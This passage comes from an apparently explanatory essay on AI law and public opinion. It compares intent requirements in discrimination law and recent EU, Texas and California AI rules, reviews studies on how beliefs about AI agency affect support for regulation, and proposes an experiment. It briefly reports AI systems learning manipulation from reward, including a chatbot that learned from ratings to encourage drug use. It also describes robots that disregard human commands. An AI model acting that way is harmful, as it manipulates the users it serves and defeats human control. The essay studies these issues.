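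Suppose that AeonTech, the invented company from the outrage experiments, uses a program that passes 100 of 500 men (20%) and 30 of 300 women (10%). Under the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of disparate impact. The women's rate is 50% of the men's, so AeonTech would have to show that the program's criteria are job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it did, the women would win by showing that the company had refused to use an equally effective method with less disparate impact.

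If they claimed disparate treatment, they would have to show more than the same numbers. They would need evidence that someone at AeonTech wanted fewer women, or that the program used sex as a criterion. Showing that the company knew about the effect may not be enough. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court said that discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the harm to a group and not merely "in spite of" it. A government that knows its policy will exclude women may therefore have no discriminatory intent. This test is stricter than the one for the boy who moved the chair, who could be liable for what he knew would happen.

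A real case about hiring software has followed the same division. Derek Mobley, who says that more than a hundred employers rejected him after using Workday's screening tools, sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let his disparate impact claims go ahead but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. She also ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Because she treated the company as the agent, she didn't need to decide whether the software was an agent too.

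Victims of disparate impact can recover lost pay and have a court change the practice, but only victims of intentional discrimination can claim punitive damages or compensation for distress. This seems a sensible compromise if contempt is a separate wrong from the loss of the job. Critics argue that disparate impact law pushes employers to hire by race or sex to avoid statistical disparities. President Trump took this view in an executive order of April 2025, in which he told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The order can't repeal the statute, so workers can still sue, but few can afford to investigate an employer's software by themselves.

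### Four recent laws

Legislators writing rules for AI have had to decide whether to require intent. The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act and California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

| Law | Operative words | Is intent necessary? |
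|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on manipulation | "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" | No, though the technique must be of a listed kind |
| Texas, on manipulation | "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" | Yes |
| Texas, on discrimination | "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" | Yes |
| California AB 316 | No defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" | Depends on the claim |
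| EU Product Liability Directive | "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" | No |

The words "or the effect" mean that a company can break the European rule without planning to distort anyone's behaviour. But the ban covers only techniques that are subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative", and the word "purposefully" raises the philosophers' dispute about whether manipulation needs an aim. An explanatory passage in the act says the company need not intend significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines add that a system may have learned manipulative techniques on its own, for example because human feedback rewarded them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests another solution, which is to attribute the intention to the designers. On this view, a designer who knows that a result is almost certain intends it indirectly, even without wanting it.

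The student may find the other conditions harder to meet. He would need to show that the feed appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision, and that it caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Losing an hour of sleep on one night would hardly count as significant harm, but losing an hour a night for months might.

The Texas law would not help him. Its rule on manipulation covers only systems intended to make people harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. If a company's chatbot learns from users' ratings to encourage a few of them to take drugs, as Williams and colleagues' model did, but nobody at the company intended this, the company hasn't broken the rule. Under the law, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show intent to discriminate. An earlier bill would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Requiring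 intent gives developers more certainty, and Texans can still sue for negligence under ordinary law. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the AI act, and doing so requires evidence of intent, which won't exist if the company was merely careless.

AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, so the company could not defend itself by saying that the feed acted on its own. The student would still have to prove negligence or whatever else his claim required, and the company could still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If it argued that no reasonable company could have foreseen the harm, the student's lawyers would at least have reason to ask what the company had tested and what it had found.

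The Product Liability Directive depends least on anyone's state of mind. It counts software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they decide whether it is defective. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological injury, so if the student lived in the EU, he could claim for a diagnosed sleep disorder, though probably not for tiredness or the quarrel with his sister. He would have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. If technical complexity made the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court could presume it once he had shown that it was likely.

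Member states may still let a company defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is what anyone could have known, so a manager's honest ignorance would not protect the company if it had viewing records of how late its users were staying up.

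## Do beliefs about AI agency change which policies people support?

Texas requires proof of intent before it punishes a company for a manipulative AI system, but the European Union does not. Voters may influence which approach other governments copy. If people who consider AI just a tool conclude that it can't hurt anyone, they would probably see less need for rules, especially rules about harm that nobody intended. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by describing AI systems in different ways and asking people what they want governments to do.

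### Corion and the cool breeze

A mental model is a person's working understanding of what a thing is and how it behaves. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 2,702 American adults read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant". The descriptions all presented Corion as able to do calculations, solve problems, and find and summarise information, but they differed in whether it could act for itself and whether it could feel.

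The autonomous Corion can switch itself on at any time. When a breeze cools the room, it turns itself on, abandons its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion cannot switch itself on, so it stays off until someone needs a new calculation. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and remains content for a long time, while the non-sentient one feels nothing.

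Experiment 1 (254 people) varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 (256 people) varied only sentience. Experiments 3 (741 people) and 4 (1,451 people) varied both, so participants read about a Corion that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The Corion that was neither is close to what people mean when they call AI "only a tool".

Participants then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three were about harm, such as whether AI may hurt future generations, and three were about bans on advanced AI, including a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans".

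In Experiment 1, people rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 after reading the autonomous version and 12 after reading the other. The autonomous version also made AI in general seem more harmful, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations (SD). But it did not significantly raise support for bans (p = .34). If autonomy had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time. Experiments 3 and 4 also found more perceived harm and no significant change in support for bans (p = .40 and .94), though in Experiment 4, the largest of the four, the rise in perceived harm was only just significant (p = .043).

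Sentience had inconsistent effects. In Experiment 2, it raised perceived harm and support for bans by about 0.3 SD each. In Experiment 3, it had no effect on perceived harm and slightly lowered support for bans, and in Experiment 4 it affected neither. One likely reason is that people in Experiment 2 read nothing about Corion's autonomy and inferred it from sentience. They rated the sentient Corion's autonomy 37 points higher than the non-sentient one's. Once the descriptions specified both autonomy and sentience, sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful. Pauketat and colleagues also point out that they ran Experiment 3 after the release of ChatGPT, when people were hearing different things about AI.

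In Experiments 3 and 4, people who read that Corion could neither act for itself nor feel anything were not significantly less supportive of bans than any other group. They are the most relevant group for testing whether people conclude from AI's lack of agency that it needs no rules.

### More worry without more support for bans

People who thought AI was more harmful were also more likely to support bans. The correlation between perceived harm and support for bans ranged from .45 to .58 across the four experiments, which is strong for this kind of research. This correlation is compatible with the finding that autonomy raised one but not the other.

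If the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans were entirely causal, raising perceived harm by 1 SD in Experiment 1 would raise support for bans by 0.51 SD. Autonomy raised perceived harm by only 0.28 SD, so it should have raised support for bans by 0.28 × 0.51, or about 0.14 SD. The table shows the same calculation for the other two experiments that varied autonomy, with their test results converted into standard deviations.

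| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Correlation of harm with bans | Expected effect on bans | p-value of actual effect on bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 SD | .51 | 0.14 SD | .34 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 SD | .45 | 0.11 SD | .40 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 SD | .58 | 0.06 SD | .94 |

The observed difference in Experiment 1 was 0.12 SD, close to the expected 0.14, but 254 people are too few to distinguish an effect of that size from chance. Researchers would need more than 8,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD.

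The correlation is probably not all causal, though. Someone who dislikes new technology may think AI is harmful and also want to ban it, without either opinion causing the other. Convincing her that AI is slightly more harmful would then change her view of bans by less than the table suggests.

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people's beliefs about one AI system may have little effect on the policies they want for AI in general. That is plausible, since an assistant that reads about the wind has little to do with AI-enhanced humans. But people's answers to the questions about harm did change, and those questions were also about AI in general.

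Together, the three experiments make it unlikely that Corion's autonomy raised support for bans by much more than 0.1 SD, though a smaller effect remains possible.

### Robots that ignore orders

An earlier experiment did find an effect on support for robotics research, which is close to a policy question. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. Some viewers were told that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Those told that the robots were autonomous felt more threatened by robots in general and opposed robotics research more strongly.

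The threats were either realistic threats (to jobs, resources and safety) or identity threats (to people's sense that humans are distinctive). Both statistically accounted for part of the opposition to research, and realistic threats often accounted for more of it.

These results may differ from the Corion results because the robot could disobey. A robot that can ignore an order to stop is obviously dangerous, whatever anyone thinks about its agency. The autonomous Corion also does as it pleases, but it spends its time reading, which poses no obvious danger. The two experiments also asked about different policies, and opposing research funding or new projects is a smaller step than supporting a global ban.

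Both experiments changed what the machine could do as well as how people thought of it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages to read about either language models or recommender systems. One version of the text on recommender systems described them as "smart engines" that make predictions, and the other as "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to make predictions.

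Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for various harms. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, safety testing, jobs and AI's overall effect on society. The combined evidence from both technologies favoured humanlike wording having no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, and was inconclusive on the other.

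This result fits poorly with Margaryan's argument that talk of machine agency hides the people in charge. Readers of the neutral text did not come to hold developers noticeably more responsible, even though it repeatedly mentioned the companies. But the humanlike wording may not have changed what people believed about the systems. When Hou and colleagues asked participants to describe a conversation with a chatbot, those who had read the humanlike text about language models used no more humanlike language than the others. The wording might also have more effect after years of exposure than after a single session.

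Another 97 people read a text about the dangers of AI and became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but their views on the responsibility of users and developers hardly changed. Hou and colleagues did not ask about policy, but short texts can affect policy views too. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating AI.

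*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an experiment that varied both text and pictures. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Their support did not depend on whether they saw virtual assistants, personal robots, menacing AIs from films or no picture. The film AIs clearly depict AI with aims of its own, so this is further evidence that people respond more to what AI might do to society than to how much it resembles an agent.

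### Risk, trust and regulation

Surveys lead to a similar conclusion, although they can't show causation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 1,099 American adults to the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Average support was 4.8 out of 7 for slowing AI development and 4.7 for bans on AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such AI, and sentient AI.

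The table shows how much support changed with each 1 SD increase in perceived risk or trust, holding the others and demographic differences constant.

| Belief | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is risky | +0.49 SD | +0.59 SD |
| Trust in government | +0.16 SD | +0.12 SD |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 SD | No significant change |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 SD | −0.16 SD |

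Perceived risk mattered most to which policies people supported, but the questions about risk partly overlap with the policies. For example, someone who agrees that AI is likely to cause human extinction is already close to saying that nobody should build AI smarter than humans.

On its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either policy. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, and trust in companies goes with less support for restrictions. The positive link between trust in government and support appears only when the analysis compares people who are alike in how much they trust AI companies and AI.

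*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In every country, people agreed on average that AI requires regulation. Those who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly, but trust in government and in technology firms made no significant difference. The result on trust partly conflicts with the AIMS survey, perhaps because agreeing that AI needs some regulation takes less trust than supporting a government that wants to slow AI down.

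Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of invented proposals with randomly combined features. A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable. This was the survey's closest measure of beliefs about AI autonomy, but the two are different, since a person can think AI is a tool and still be unable to predict its effect on the job market.

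Neither survey analysis used a measure of how much agency people see in AI. The AIMS survey included questions about this elsewhere, and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that Americans saw more mind in AI in 2023 than in 2021. They also felt more threatened by it and were more supportive of bans on sentience-related technologies. These trends fit the idea that seeing a mind in AI makes people want restrictions. But ChatGPT came out between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, and it could have caused each of the three changes separately.

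### A database, a script or a brain

Many people think of chatbots in ways that leave little room for agency. In a Searchlight Institute survey, 45% of respondents thought that a chatbot looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script. Both beliefs are wrong, since a language model generates its answer piece by piece, and both describe a machine that makes even fewer choices than the video feed does.

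Yet people evidently don't need to see AI as an agent to want rules for it. Most respondents wanted regulation, and about two-thirds pictured a chatbot as a database or a script. Even if everyone in the remaining third wanted regulation, at least a sixth of the whole sample must have both wanted it and pictured a chatbot in one of those two ways. The true overlap is probably much larger.

People who believe AI lacks agency may still want it regulated for reasons unrelated to what a chatbot does by itself, such as privacy or jobs. In a Vanderbilt University poll reported in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), 37% of Americans were worried about job security because of AI. Someone can believe that AI never harms anyone unless a person misuses it, and still want the government to stop employers from using it to replace workers.

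People disagree about what AI is. When researchers asked 250 people to define it for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), some described a form of computation or something that humans program, while others described a sentient, autonomous being. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues collected 11,790 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. Common ones included a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. Over that period, the metaphors became warmer and, by the researchers' measure, 34% more humanlike.

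In Cheng and colleagues' survey, people whose metaphors for AI were warmer and more humanlike tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it. In the AIMS survey, people who trusted AI more were less supportive of restrictions. If both patterns hold for the same people, those who see AI as a friend or a teacher may want less regulation than those who see it as a thief. All three metaphors treat AI as an agent with aims, so support for regulation may depend on whether people think the agent is on their side. This is only a guess, because Cheng and colleagues did not ask about regulation, and two correlations from different surveys do not establish a third.

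Metaphors can influence policy views outside AI. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people who read about crime as a virus were more likely to favour rehabilitation than those who read about it as a beast. But "tool" and "agent" may not be competing metaphors for AI. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists "agent" and "optimization process" among terms for how AI works, and "tool" among terms for how people relate to it. Someone could call the video feed an agent because it pursues a goal and also a tool because a company uses it.

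In the Vanderbilt poll, majorities of both parties favoured regulating AI (61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that people in both parties believe the government has done too little. In the same Annenberg poll, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research, but only 17% for mental health and well-being.

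People can want AI to be regulated without expecting regulation to work. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% of American adults trust the United States at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively, and 47% trust it little or not at all.

When support for regulation is already high, it is harder for an experiment to show that something raises it further. An experiment could still detect a drop if calling AI a tool made people much less interested in regulation. But "regulation" could mean anything from a warning label to a ban, and a person who supports the general idea may still reject a rule that makes companies pay for harm they didn't intend.

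### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows whether denying that an AI system is an agent lowers support for rules on unintended harm. Support for banning advanced AI is a poor measure of support for such rules, because people may want a ban out of fear that AI will escape human control. Someone who considers AI a tool could dismiss that fear and still want the maker of a harmful app to pay compensation. Participants in Bigman and colleagues' study held a company less liable when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, but the legal claim in the scenario required intent, so the result may not apply to rules on unintended harm.

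A FrameWorks Institute experiment with 1,557 American adults came close to the right design. Some participants read that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data. Others read the same definition plus a statement that AI lacks awareness or consciousness "like humans do". Everyone then rated policies such as independent audits and severe fines for companies that keep their data secret.

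However, the institute compared each message with reading nothing, whereas the question here requires comparing the two definitions with each other. Denying that AI is conscious is also different from denying that it has agency. A later experiment measured support for letting people sue companies whose AI products cause harm, but none of its messages denied that AI is conscious.

A direct test could use the video feed. Every participant would read that the software ranks videos by expected watch time, that it adjusts itself to raise watch time, and that nobody at the company wants to hurt users. Half would read that the software is only a tool with no aims of its own, and the other half that it is an agent because it pursues a goal and finds its own ways of reaching it. The software would do the same things in both versions, unlike Corion or the disobedient robots.

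Half of each group would also read that the feed keeps some users awake until three in the morning. If people reason that a tool can't harm anyone, the word "tool" should reduce support for rules mainly among those who haven't read about the lost sleep, because the others already know that the feed can do harm.

Participants would then say how strongly they support four proposals:

- Users can sue the company for harm its software causes, even if nobody intended it.
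- The company must test how its design affects users' sleep and fix any problems it finds.
- The state can fine the company if it deliberately exploits its users.
- The government bans feeds that maximise watch time.

If people infer that AI needs no rules because it has no agency, we would expect them to support the lawsuits and the testing duty less. That inference wouldn't reduce their support for fining deliberate exploitation, because a company can use a tool to exploit people on purpose. If support for all four proposals fell by the same amount, the likelier explanation would be that the word "tool" makes AI sound less alarming in general.

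Each proposal should have a stated cost, such as a higher price for the app, since people may agree to almost any rule that appears to be free. After rating the proposals, participants would say whether the feed can harm or manipulate anyone, how angry they are and whom they blame. Asking these questions earlier might prompt the reasoning that the experiment is trying to detect. If the tool description made people less likely to think the feed could cause harm and also less supportive of lawsuits, that would be good evidence that some of them support lawsuits less because they doubt the feed can cause harm. If they still thought it harmful but were less angry, the weaker support would more likely come from the reduced anger.

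A sample of about 3,100 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1 SD difference in average support between the tool and agent versions. A further group should read neither description, to show whether "tool" lowers support or "agent" raises it. The researchers should also ask participants before the experiment how they think of AI. Someone who has believed for years that a chatbot is a database may not change their mind after reading one paragraph, and a null result would mean little if the descriptions hadn't changed anyone's beliefs.
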